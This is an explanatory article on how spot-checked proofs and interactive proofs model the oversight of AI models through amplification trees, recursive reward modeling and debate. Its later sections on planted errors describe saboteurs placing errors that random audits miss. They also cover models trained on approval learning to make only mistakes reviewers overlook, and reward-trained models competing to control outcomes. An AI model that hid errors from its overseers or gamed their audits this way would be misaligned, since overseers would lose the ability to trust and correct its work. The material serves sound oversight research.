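# Static checkable proofs and interactive proofs as models of amplification trees and debate

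## Two ways to check a long argument without reading it all

A proof system lets a party with little computing power decide whether to believe a claim from a party with much more. Proof systems are studied in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they need. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have drawn on them to study how people might supervise an AI model whose work is too long or too difficult to check in full. Most of that research builds on one of two ideas. The checker can read a fixed written proof at a few randomly chosen places, or it can question someone and choose each question based on the answers so far.

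A small example shows how differently the two ideas perform. The argument is a binary tree. The conclusion at the top rests on two claims, each of these rests on two more, and so on for ten levels, down to 1,024 leaves, which are claims simple enough for a person to check directly. Each claim above the leaves is true exactly when both claims directly beneath it are true. One leaf is false, so the conclusion is false.

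A judge who reads ten of the 1,024 leaves at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. For a 90% chance, the judge would have to read 922 leaves. An opponent who knows where the false leaf is can point to whichever of the top two claims is false, then to the false claim beneath it, and so on down the tree. Each choice halves the number of leaves in dispute, so after ten choices a single leaf remains, and the judge checks it. A malicious opponent cannot use the same procedure to discredit a sound argument, because every path through a tree without errors ends at a true leaf.

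Random checking does much better when errors are common. If a tenth of the leaves were false, each check would miss with probability 0.9, and 22 checks would all miss with probability 0.9²², or roughly 0.1. The judge would catch an error about 90% of the time without anyone's help, even in a tree with a million leaves. The choice between the two methods depends on how many leaves are false when the conclusion is false, and on whether someone who knows where the false leaves are has a reason to point them out.

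### Provers, verifiers and their guarantees

*Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) sets out the two standard roles, prover and verifier. The prover tries to convince the verifier, who runs the checking procedure and decides. The verifier does not trust the prover, since otherwise no proof would be needed. In the tree, the prover is whoever put the argument forward, and the verifier is the judge.

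A proof system needs two properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim when a prover defends it honestly. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever strategy the prover uses. The soundness error is the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. In Goldreich's definition of an interactive proof, the verifier must always accept true claims and must reject false ones with probability at least 1/2. Repeating the proof *k* times reduces an error of 1/2 to 2⁻ᵏ, so twenty repetitions bring it below one in a million.

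Repetition helps far less when a single run rarely catches a false leaf. The check of ten random leaves has perfect completeness, but with one false leaf its soundness error is 99%, and the judge would need about 71 runs to get it below 1/2. With the knowledgeable opponent, the error is zero, provided the opponent knows which leaf is false and points to it.

Goldreich distinguishes proofs that are static objects from proofs that are processes. A mathematical proof is a fixed sequence of statements that anyone can read later, in any order. A witness in court establishes facts by withstanding cross-examination, in which the lawyer's next question depends on the last answer. In complexity theory, a static certificate is a proof that the prover completes before the verifier chooses what to read. In an interactive proof, the prover and verifier exchange messages, and the verifier's later questions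 depend on the prover's earlier answers. A classical interactive proof has one prover and no opponent.

Interaction helps only when the prover cannot predict the verifier's questions. If the verifier followed a fixed rule, the prover could work out every question beforehand and hand over all the answers as a static certificate. *Randomized Verification*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes by Eric Blais, gives an example. A prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabeling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess and is right half the time. Running two such tests in parallel cuts the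 soundness error, the chance that a false claim passes, to 1/4. Nobody knows of a short written certificate that could replace this test.

A static certificate, such as an ordinary written proof, can fail because of one invalid inference, as in the tree with one false leaf. A reader who samples a few lines will probably miss it. Proof systems that rely on random spot checks therefore require the prover to rewrite the proof in a redundant form, so that any attempted proof of a false claim has errors in many places.

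### Three schemes for supervising AI models

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method called amplification. A person splits a difficult question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with a somewhat stronger model. For example, to compare two designs for a transit system, the person might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and the copy answering the cost question might in turn ask about construction and maintenance.

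Recursive reward modeling trains models on people's evaluations instead of on combined answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes how people evaluate each new model's work with help from a model they trained the same way on an easier task. For example, a person judging a fantasy novel could have assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. People would have trained those assistants by rating summaries and assessments.

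Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), sets two models against each other. Both state an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

All three schemes involve a tree. In amplification, the tree consists of questions and their subquestions. In recursive reward modeling, it consists of evaluations and the smaller evaluations that support them. Someone who audits a random sample of either tree is like the judge who reads ten leaves. Debate corresponds to the judge with an opponent. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described it similarly in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan: one debater has a tree in mind, and the other walks down it looking for a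 flawed leaf.

An amplification tree matches a static certificate only loosely, because amplification does not produce a finished tree. Christiano and colleagues perform only one step of decomposition in each iteration, and they regard the decomposition as an artifact of training that the final model need not follow. Somebody would have to write out the tree and keep it unchanged before anyone could spot-check it.

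### Complexity classes and oracles

Complexity theorists usually state results about proof systems in terms of the class of problems a given kind of verifier can handle. In the table below, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and "exponential" means growing like 2 raised to such a power.

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
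| NP | Problems where an algorithm can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given a written proof | Does this road network have a round trip that visits every town exactly once? |
| MA | The same, except that the verifier may toss coins and has a small chance of error | Does this polynomial have a shorter formula? |
| PSPACE | Problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win at Go, on a board of any size, with a limit on the number of moves? |
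| EXP | Problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time | Can the first player force a win at chess, on a board of any size, with no limit on moves? |
| NEXP | Problems where an algorithm can check a "yes" in exponential time, given an exponentially long proof | Does a round trip exist in a network so large that only a short program can describe it? |

Each class contains the ones above it. P is provably smaller than EXP, and NP is provably smaller than NEXP, but most of the other gaps are conjectures.

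Leike and colleagues use the round trip to show why evaluating can be easier than doing. Anyone can check a given route by ticking off the towns, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time. The size of that gap is less certain than it used to be. Many results in the field relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the standard hard problem in NP. It conjectures that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm's exponent grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). That is less than any fixed fraction of *n* once *n* is large enough, but the running time still outgrows every polynomial, so the refutation doesn't settle whether P and NP differ.

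Of these classes, MA is the closest to a static certificate with random checks. In the table's example, which comes from Blais's notes, the prover sends a shorter formula and claims that it computes the same polynomial as the original. The verifier puts the same random numbers into both formulas and compares the results. Two different polynomials of low degree rarely agree at a random point. If neither has a degree above 100 and the verifier draws each number from a range of a million, a wrong formula passes with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The prover has to send the formula before the verifier draws the numbers, because a prover who knew them could choose a wrong formula that matches the original at those numbers.

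An oracle is a function that an algorithm can query in one step but cannot inspect. In research on oversight, the oracle usually stands for human judgment, as in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). For example, a long computation might run mostly by itself but occasionally ask a person which of two summaries is fairer. An oracle can also stand for an outside database. Oracles matter for the theory because some of the most powerful interactive proofs rewrite every step of a computation as algebra, and a person's judgment cannot be rewritten that way. A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties have access to any oracle. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives a prominent example of a theorem that does not relativize: interactive proofs with a single prover can handle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

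### Optimal play and trained models

For AI training, all such theorems are analogies, because they show what optimal play achieves under given rules, not what a trained model will do. Irving and colleagues call their own complexity arguments "analogies only". They do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE, and they accept that no practical system will play optimally. They conclude from the theory that, in principle, the supervisor's weakness need not limit the model.

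The classical definition of completeness requires only that some convincing prover exist, and it allows that prover unlimited computing power. Training has to find a good prover with limited resources, and Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees it will. They describe a cycle that could prevent it. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Barnes makes the related point that winning a single debate is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser played reasonably well and raised the relevant criticisms. If the opponent cannot find the false leaf in the tree, the judge checks a true one and accepts the wrong conclusion.

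The verifier is also an idealization. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes algorithmic verifiers from human ones. In the formal analyses of debate and of single-prover protocols, the verifier is an algorithm, and the occasional human judgments count as correct by definition. A human verifier may carry out a check wrongly, so a guarantee has to include how often this happens as well as how often a properly executed check passes a false claim. Suppose the judge of the 1,024-leaf tree misjudges one leaf in twenty, whether the leaf is true or false. Even if the opponent leads the judge to the false leaf without a mistake, the verdict will be wrong 5% of the time. Spot checks suffer more if a single bad leaf is enough for rejection. With 22 leaves to read and independent errors, the judge would reject a flawless argument about 68% of the time.

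## A written proof read at a few random places

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is the exact model of a static certificate that a verifier spot-checks. The prover writes down a string of bits. The verifier, who knows the claim, tosses coins to pick a few positions in the string, reads the bits there, and accepts or rejects. Goldreich sets the same standard as for interactive proofs, including that the verifier must reject a false claim with probability at least 1/2. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur’s Proof of the PCP Theorem*, stress that this bound must hold for every false claim and every string, not just on average over typical mistakes.

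The number of coin tosses limits how long the proof can usefully be. There are 2ʳ possible outcomes of *r* tosses, so a verifier that reads *q* bits after each outcome can reach at most *q* · 2ʳ positions. With thirty tosses and five bits per check, it can cover a proof of up to about 5 billion bits. A verifier that tosses logarithmically many coins therefore works with a proof of polynomial length.

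### Why an ordinary proof is not a PCP

A verifier who reads an ordinary proof at random places may learn almost nothing. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (Sudan, 2009) shows this with 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each restricting three true-or-false variables, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The claim is that some assignment of values satisfies every clause, and the natural proof is the assignment itself. Suppose the verifier picks one clause at random and reads the three bits it depends on. If the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier always accepts. If the claim is false, every assignment breaks at least one clause, but for some false claims there is an assignment that breaks only one. If such a formula has a million clauses, a verifier given that assignment accepts the false claim 999,999 times in a million.

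Sudan uses the word gap for the minimum probability that a verifier rejects a false claim. Here the gap is one divided by the number of clauses, so if there are a million clauses and only one is broken, the verifier would need about 693,000 checks to catch it with probability 1/2.

A step-by-step mathematical proof has the same weakness. Sudan mentions the "proofs" that 1 = 2, which hide a single mistake among correct steps. The argument tree with one false leaf has a gap of 1/1,024. A PCP avoids this problem by using a proof format in which any false proof must contain many errors.

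### The PCP theorem

By the PCP theorem, every true claim in NP has a proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check by using logarithmically many random bits and reading a constant number of the proof's bits, however long the claim or the proof is. Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy completed the first proof of the theorem in 1992, without relying on any unproven conjecture.

*A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for 3-coloring, the problem of coloring the dots of a network with three colors so that no two linked dots match. If such a coloring exists, some string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept with probability 1. If none exists, the verifier rejects every string with probability at least γ, a positive constant that doesn't depend on the network's size. 3-coloring is NP-complete, meaning that any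 problem in NP can be translated into it, so the result covers all of NP.

The soundness error of one run is at most 1 − γ, and *k* independent runs reduce this bound to (1 − γ)ᵏ. If γ were 0.01, 69 runs would bring the error just below 1/2, and every further 69 would halve it again. Radhakrishnan and Sudan cite an estimate that the original 1992 verifier needed about a million bits to reach an error near 1/2. Johan Håstad later got arbitrarily close to 1/2 with three bits, and Goldreich says five are enough to reach 1/2 exactly. Twenty runs at five bits each bring the error below one in a million and read only 100 bits, however long the proof is.

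The verifier still has to read the claim and work out where to look in the proof, and the prover has to convert an ordinary certificate into the new format. Both tasks take polynomial time. In the most compact versions, the conversion lengthens the proof only by a factor of some power of the logarithm of its length.

The verifier needs its random coins. If it always read the same few bits for a given claim, anyone could try every combination of values for those bits and see whether the verifier would accept one. That would settle the claim in polynomial time without a prover, so such a system could handle only problems in P.

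### How a table of parities spreads an error

The power of a PCP comes from redundancy. Goldreich illustrates this with the Hadamard code, which replaces a short string with a table of the parities of all groups of its bits. The parity of a group is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 otherwise. For example, the assignment 101 means *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₃ = 1. Its three bits form eight groups, counting the empty one, so the table has eight entries. The last column shows the effect of changing the middle bit, which makes the assignment 111.

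| Group of bits | Parity for 101 | Parity for 111 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₃ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | **1** |
| *x*₂ + *x*₃ | 1 | **0** |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₃ | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1 | **0** |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ | 0 | **1** |

Changing the single bit *x*₂ changes four of the eight entries, because *x*₂ belongs to exactly half the groups. Any other change to the assignment also alters exactly half the entries, because a parity flips when its group contains an odd number of the changed bits, and exactly half of all groups do. Even if two assignments of a thousand bits differ in only one bit, their parity tables differ in half their entries, so a verifier who compares one random entry will notice the difference with probability 1/2.

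### What the tests have to check

A dishonest prover can write anything in the table, including bits that are not the parities of any assignment. The verifier therefore has to test both that the table is close to a valid encoding and that the encoded assignment satisfies the constraints.

Suppose a prover falsely claims that three people can be split into two teams, 0 and 1, with every pair on different teams. The constraints are the parity equations *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 1 and *x*₁ + *x*₃ = 1. The assignment 101 breaks only the last equation.

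The verifier checks the encoding with a linearity test. It picks two groups at random and combines them, dropping any bit that appears in both. In a valid table, the entry for the combined group is the parity of the two original entries. For example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₂ + *x*₃ combine into *x*₁ + *x*₃, and their entries in the table for 101 are 1, 1 and 0. A prover who wanted to satisfy all three team constraints would have to write 1 in all three places, and the test would fail on this pair of groups because the parity of 1 and 1 is 0.

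If the prover altered one entry of the valid table, say the one for *x*₂ + *x*₃, then 18 of the 64 possible pairs (28%) would reveal the change. Goldreich gives a cautious bound for tables of any size. If a table differs from every valid encoding in more than 2% of its entries, one test rejects it with probability at least 1%. About 460 tests, which read fewer than 1,400 bits in total, raise that minimum to 99%.

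A table with very few wrong entries may still pass, so the verifier reconstructs each value it needs from two other entries instead of relying on a single one. This is called self-correction. Suppose the entry for *x*₂ + *x*₃ is wrongly 0. The verifier picks a random group, say *x*₁ alone, and reads its entry, which is 1. It then reads the entry for *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, which is 0. The parity of these two entries is 1, the correct value. Only two of the eight possible choices of group would involve the wrong entry and give the wrong answer. In a large table with at most 2% of its entries wrong, self-correction fails at most 4% of the time.

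To check the constraints, the verifier tosses a coin for each one, adds up those that come up heads, and checks only the total. Checking a single constraint at random would almost always miss one broken constraint in a million. With the coins, if any constraints are broken, the total is wrong whenever the coins select an odd number of them, which happens half the time. In the team example, the coins might select *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1 and *x*₁ + *x*₃ = 1. Added together, these require *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 0. The table for 101 lists 1 for *x*₂ + *x*₃, so the verifier rejects.

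With a million constraints, the total might involve thousands of variables. The verifier can still check it with little work, because the prover has already written down the parity of every group.

Equations this simple need no proof, since anyone can solve a system of them efficiently. Goldreich's construction uses equations that also contain products such as *x*₁*x*₂, and solving those is NP-complete. The prover adds a larger table with the parities of all groups of products, and the verifier also tests whether both tables encode the same assignment. If they do not, each run of this test detects the mismatch with probability at least 1/4. Every test reads between two and four bits, so the total number of bits read stays constant. However, the proof is very long, because the table of products has 2 to the power *n*² entries for *n* variables, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries for 100 variables.

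### From exponential to polynomial length

Polynomials provide the same redundancy in far less space. In the construction by Amireddy and colleagues, the prover turns the coloring into a low-degree polynomial in several variables and lists its value at every point of a finite space. As in the MA example, two different polynomials of low degree agree on only a small fraction of the points, at most *d*/*q*, where *d* is the degree and *q* is the number of elements in the number system. When *q* is much larger than *d*, changing the color of one dot changes nearly the whole list.

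The prover also supplies, for each straight line through the space, the one-variable polynomial that describes the values along it. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and checks that the line's polynomial agrees with the list at that point. This check serves the same purpose as the linearity test. If it rarely fails, the list must be close to a polynomial of low degree. But the description of a line is too long to read with a constant number of queries, since its length grows with a power of log *n*.

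Earlier proofs of the theorem dealt with this by composition. An inner PCP certifies that the outer verifier would have accepted the entries it would have read, so those entries don't have to be read in full. The 1992 proof needs two such steps. In 2006 Irit Dinur gave a different proof that widens the gap directly. It starts with a constraint system in which a false claim may break only one of *m* constraints. Each round at least doubles the fraction of broken constraints, until it reaches a fixed constant, and lengthens the system by at most a constant factor. A million constraints take about 20 rounds. Since the number of rounds grows as log *m*, the final length is still polynomial.

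Two 2025 papers simplified the algebraic route. *Ideals, Macaulay Bases, and PCPs* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof with a single composition step. Shortly afterwards, *Proving the PCP Theorem with 1.5 proof compositions* (Goldreich, 2025) reached a similar result by writing the entries of a polynomial-based PCP in the Hadamard code, a step Goldreich counts as half a composition.

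The 2026 proof by Amireddy and colleagues has no composition steps. It stores the line polynomials in a new way, so that a verifier can test them by reading a few bits. The prover replaces each power with a product of variables that stand for its digits. For example, *x*³⁷ becomes the variable for "3 in the tens place" times the variable for "7 in the units place". This turns a polynomial of degree up to 99 in one variable into a polynomial of degree 2 in twenty variables, and a verifier can test for degree 2 by reading very few values. The verifier and the honest prover each take about a page of pseudocode, and Troy Lee has formalized the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

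All the algebraic versions require the constraints as explicit formulas, which is why the theorem fails with black-box judges.

### The proof must be fixed before the questions

The soundness guarantee holds only if the proof string is fixed before the verifier tosses its coins. In the 3-SAT check, any single clause is easy to satisfy, so a prover who hears which clause the verifier picked can always supply three suitable bits. In the team example, the prover can answer "different teams" for whichever pair the verifier names, because the answers contradict each other only when all three are taken together. The linearity test fails in the same way, because a prover who sees all three positions can give any two bits and then their parity. Repeating the checks does not help, since such a prover always passes.

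A prover who learns the coin tosses before writing the proof has the same advantage. The number of attempts should also be limited. If the soundness error is one in a thousand and a prover submits a thousand false proofs, at least one may well pass, even if the verifier tosses fresh coins each time.

These requirements are easy to meet with a stored document but hard to meet with a party that answers on request. Asking an AI model for bit 4,017 of its proof counts as a PCP query only if something ensures that the model would have given the same bit whatever else the verifier asked. Goldreich points out that a prover that receives several queries in one message can answer the same query differently depending on which others came with it.

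Sudan traces the idea of a fixed proof to work by Lance Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser on provers that behave like oracles. Such a prover prepares a table of answers to every possible question and keeps to it, even when a different answer would now be more convincing. They found that two ordinary provers can imitate this if they cannot communicate. The verifier asks each prover one of two related questions and compares the replies. Neither prover knows what the other was asked, so either takes a risk by departing from a common table. Hash commitments and rewinding can hold a single prover to its answers. When a debate's judge reads only a few places in the transcript, the transcript also needs to be fixed before the judge reads it.

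### Proofs too long to write down

The theorem also extends to much longer proofs. If checking an ordinary proof of a claim takes time *t*, a verifier can check a PCP of that claim with a constant number of queries and a number of coin tosses proportional to log *t*. When *t* is exponential in the length of the claim, log *t* is only polynomial, so a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in NEXP. The proof is exponentially long, but the verifier needs only the addresses of the positions it reads, and 100 bits can specify any one of 2¹⁰⁰ positions. László Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund had already shown in 1990 that a polynomial-time verifier can check all of NEXP by questioning two separated provers.

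A proof with 2¹⁰⁰ positions, one for each leaf of a binary argument tree with 100 levels, is too long to store. It can exist only as a rule for computing each bit on demand, so the verifier again has to ensure that the answer to one question does not depend on the other questions. If the answers are fixed in this way, the verifier can check any claim in NEXP. With a single prover that is free to adapt its answers, it can check only claims in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is smaller.

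## Amplification and recursive reward modeling trees checked by random audits

Amplification trains a model to answer any question in an argument tree on request, so the model can represent a tree too large to write down. A person could then audit the tree by picking questions at random and checking the answers. How much the audit proves depends on how many wrong answers it takes to make the conclusion wrong, which is just one if every answer has to be right.

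### How amplification builds its tree

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. H asks a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and reads X's answer to each before writing the next. The record of one round contains the question, the subquestions, X's answers and H's final answer.

H takes part in only some of the rounds. A second model learns from the records of those rounds to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers. This imitator then runs many more rounds with X, and X learns to give the final answers directly. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that H can answer alone. Once X has learned those, H can use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X then learns too.

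Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in the role of H. In one task, X received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to find an item's position after up to 63 shuffles. The program split 32 shuffles into 16 followed by 16, and so on down to a single shuffle, which it could look up. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The program supplied 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of the tree, because a correct answer at one level needs several correct answers at the level below. The tasks were chosen to split neatly, so the experiments don't show whether people can decompose real problems.

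### How recursive reward modeling helps the evaluator

In the scheme that Leike and colleagues describe, the user trains the first agent unaided and trains each later agent with help from earlier ones. If a new agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, earlier agents might report on whether it ran the experiments correctly, whether the results are new and whether the paper describes them accurately. The user combines these reports into a score, and the new agent learns to produce papers that score well.

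Leike and colleagues stress that the reports must cover every aspect of the work that matters. If nobody evaluates some aspect, the new agent may change it in any direction that raises its score. They also leave open whether a helper's small mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train. If the errors stay bounded, the user can argue by induction that every agent in the sequence is trustworthy, since each trustworthy agent helps to train the next.

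### Where the trees match a certificate

Both trees have counterparts to the parts of a static proof system.

| Proof system | Amplification | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Every question and answer in the tree | The work, its score and all the reports behind the score |
| Query | Opening one question, with its subquestions and their answers | Opening one report, with any reports it relies on |
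| Verifier | A person who checks that the answer follows | A person who checks that the report is accurate |

In practice, nobody writes out the certificate. Amplification stores only single rounds from many different trees. X also changes throughout training, so an answer may change after it passes an audit.

An auditor could solve this second problem by freezing the models and removing any randomness from their answers. Christiano and colleagues designed X to answer each question in a batch independently, so a frozen X would give the same answer to a question whatever else the auditor asked. This meets the PCP requirement that the prover fix the proof before the verifier chooses what to read, even though most of the tree is never written out. But the tree lacks the redundant encoding that would turn one mistake into many.

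### What a random audit can promise

An inference is valid if correct answers at one level always lead to a correct answer at the level above. If every leaf is true and every inference is valid, then by induction from the leaves up, every answer in the tree is correct, including the root. So if the root is wrong, the tree contains at least one false leaf or invalid inference, though we can't infer how many.

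A false leaf can make every answer above it wrong without making the error much easier for a random audit to find. In a binary tree with 20 levels below the root, 21 of the 2,097,151 answers would then be wrong. An auditor who checks whether each answer follows from the ones beneath it would object only to the leaf, because the other 20 wrong answers follow correctly from a false premise.

Let *f* be the fraction of nodes that contain an error of their own, either a false leaf or an invalid inference. A random check misses with probability 1 − *f*. If the auditor makes *k* independent checks and recognizes every error, the chance of catching at least one is

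1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

For a 95% chance, *k* has to be about 3/*f*.

| Share of nodes with an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The formula also implies that if 299 random checks find no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the nodes contain errors. In the 2,097,151-node tree, that still allows for about 20,000 nodes with errors.

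### Trees in which every node must be right

If each node of that tree has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the whole tree has only a 12% chance of being free of errors. An audit of 1,000 nodes would catch an error about 0.1% of the time, so the tree would pass almost every such audit even though it probably contains an error.

Repeating the work at every node is more effective. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the researchers gave fresh copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and collected answers until one was ahead by three votes. They completed the puzzle without a mistake.

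If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the correct answer wins such a vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³).

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion times. The chance of any mistake in a million moves is then about 0.1%, whereas without voting a mistake would be practically certain.

Random sampling was still useful before the full run, when Meyerson and colleagues tested models on a random subset of moves to estimate their error rates and decide how large a voting lead to require. They could measure errors because they knew the correct move at every position. Voting also needs errors to be largely independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 random moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. During the full run, however, it repeatedly got some moves wrong, and one move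 needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers made these repeated errors less common.

The method suits small steps with a single correct answer. When each copy has to make many decisions, two copies rarely produce the same sequence, so votes no longer accumulate on one answer and the number of copies needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, many good transit plans are possible, and two copies of a model would be unlikely to write the same one.

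### Trees that take majorities

A tree can also use voting. Suppose each answer is the majority of three answers below it, and each of those three is wrong with independent probability *p*. The majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If 10% of the leaves are wrong, the error rate falls to 2.8% one level up, then to 0.23%, 0.0016% and, at the fourth level, less than one in a billion. An auditor who finds that a tenth of the leaves are wrong can therefore still trust the conclusion. The audit only has to show that the error rate is well below one half, which takes far fewer checks than showing there are no errors.

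This calculation assumes that the combining steps never fail. Evans and Schulman (2003) give the formula for unreliable ones, in work on computing with faulty components. If a combining step reports the wrong result with probability *ε*, and its three inputs are each wrong with probability *a*, its output is wrong with probability

(1 − *ε*)(*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*)) + *ε*((1 − *a*)³ + 3*a*(1 − *a*)²).

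With *ε* at 5%, an input error rate of 10% falls to 7.5%, and further levels reduce it to about 6% at best. If *ε* is 1/6 or more, the output is wrong more often than the inputs, a limit John von Neumann identified. A person who misreads one vote in five would make the tree less reliable with every level.

### Planted errors

The audit formula holds wherever the errors are, as long as the auditor chooses nodes at random from a fixed tree. But a saboteur can choose the smallest set of errors that changes the conclusion, which is a single error if every node must be right.

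In a tree of three-way majorities, the saboteur has to corrupt two of the three answers at each level. With ten levels, the saboteur has to corrupt 1,024 of 59,049 leaves, or 1.7%. Random errors at a rate of 10% would almost never change this tree's conclusion. If the other leaves are all true, 172 checks give a 95% chance of finding a planted error. But if a tenth of the leaves are already wrong, the auditor has to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of about 11.6%. Keeping both false alarms and misses at 5% then takes roughly 4,300 checks.

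A single vote among all 59,049 leaves would be much harder to corrupt. The saboteur would need 29,525 false leaves, and if only those were false, five random checks would find at least one of them 97% of the time. The vote is more secure because changing the answer requires many errors, a condition that later work on debate and spot checks makes precise.

A saboteur can also choose errors that the auditor is likely to overlook. If a fraction *f* of the nodes are wrong and the auditor recognizes an error with probability *c*, the chance of catching at least one in *k* random checks is 1 − (1 − *fc*)ᵏ. With a tenth of the nodes wrong and *c* at 5%, 29 checks catch an error about 14% of the time, compared with 95% if the auditor recognized every error. If nobody can recognize the error, *c* is zero for any auditor and no number of checks will help.

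Training can produce such errors without any intent to deceive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that models trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so their remaining mistakes are mostly ones reviewers miss. It also warns about errors that arise only when results are combined. In its example, ten papers by an AI agent each give evidence that the agent's successor is safe, but all ten depend on the same uncertain assumption. A reader who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident, even if each paper's stated uncertainty is correct. In a tree, that mistake would appear only at the node that combines the ten results, and a random audit would probably not pick that node.

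The two schemes differ in how likely deliberate sabotage is. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers what each tree would become if training worked perfectly. When the model learns by imitation, the limit is a vast tree of people consulting people, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The tree for recursive reward modeling also contains models trained to maximize reward. Hubinger warns that if those models have goals that depend on the final result, they might compete to control it. People in HCH could also act badly, but the designers have more say over which people take part and what they do.

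### What an error-free tree could compute

These trees could answer very hard questions if every node answered correctly. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger assumes that the person can do any polynomial-time computation and consult the model, and that training produces an optimal model. A scheme then "accesses" a complexity class if, for each problem in the class, the person has a strategy that makes the optimal model always answer correctly.

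Hubinger first showed that both amplification and recursive reward modeling access PSPACE. The best earlier result for recursive reward modeling was NP. Take a computation that needs only polynomial memory. The person writes down the initial contents of the memory and asks the model what result the computation gives from there. To answer such a question, the person carries out one step of the computation, then reports the result if the computation has finished and otherwise asks the model the same question about the new contents. Each round takes polynomial time because the memory fits into one message. An optimal model is right when one step remains, so it is also right when two remain, and so on back to the beginning. For recursive reward modeling, the person scores each answer by how close it is to the one this procedure gives, and the optimal model then gives the same answers.

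An exponentially long computation may use more memory than fits in a message. A commenter on the post sketched a way to handle this, and in July 2020 Hubinger published a follow-up that raised the bound for both schemes to EXP. The person now asks about one memory cell at one moment, for example which symbol is in cell 5,000 after two million steps. The answer depends on only a few facts about the previous step, which the person asks the model for. The questions stay short because even exponentially large cell numbers and times have only polynomially many digits.

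Both results are lower bounds, so the schemes might be able to do more. Hubinger showed that if messages may contain pointers to texts of any length, amplification can handle every problem that an algorithm can solve at all.

These results give a much weaker guarantee than the soundness of a PCP, which protects the verifier against every possible prover. The person in Hubinger's setup can trust the answer only if they know that the model is optimal, and they have no way to check that. The PSPACE construction is also very poorly suited to random audits, because its tree is a single chain that may have exponentially many links, and one wrong link can change the result.

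Another commenter objected that no physical machine could be optimal in this sense. The objection rests on the assumption that real machines cannot solve problems outside P as the inputs grow. If the objection is right, a safety argument about optimal models does not cover any model that people could build. The objection to the PSPACE result also depends on the unproven conjecture that P and PSPACE differ, but the objection to the EXP result needs no such conjecture because P is provably smaller than EXP.

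Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models may not carry over to real ones, but replied that this need not count against the schemes and means only that they need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. Another participant found Hubinger's proofs less informative than the one for debate, because they have people simulate a computer step by step, which nobody expects people to do in practice. In the debate proof, the debaters narrow down a disagreement, much as they are supposed to in a real debate.

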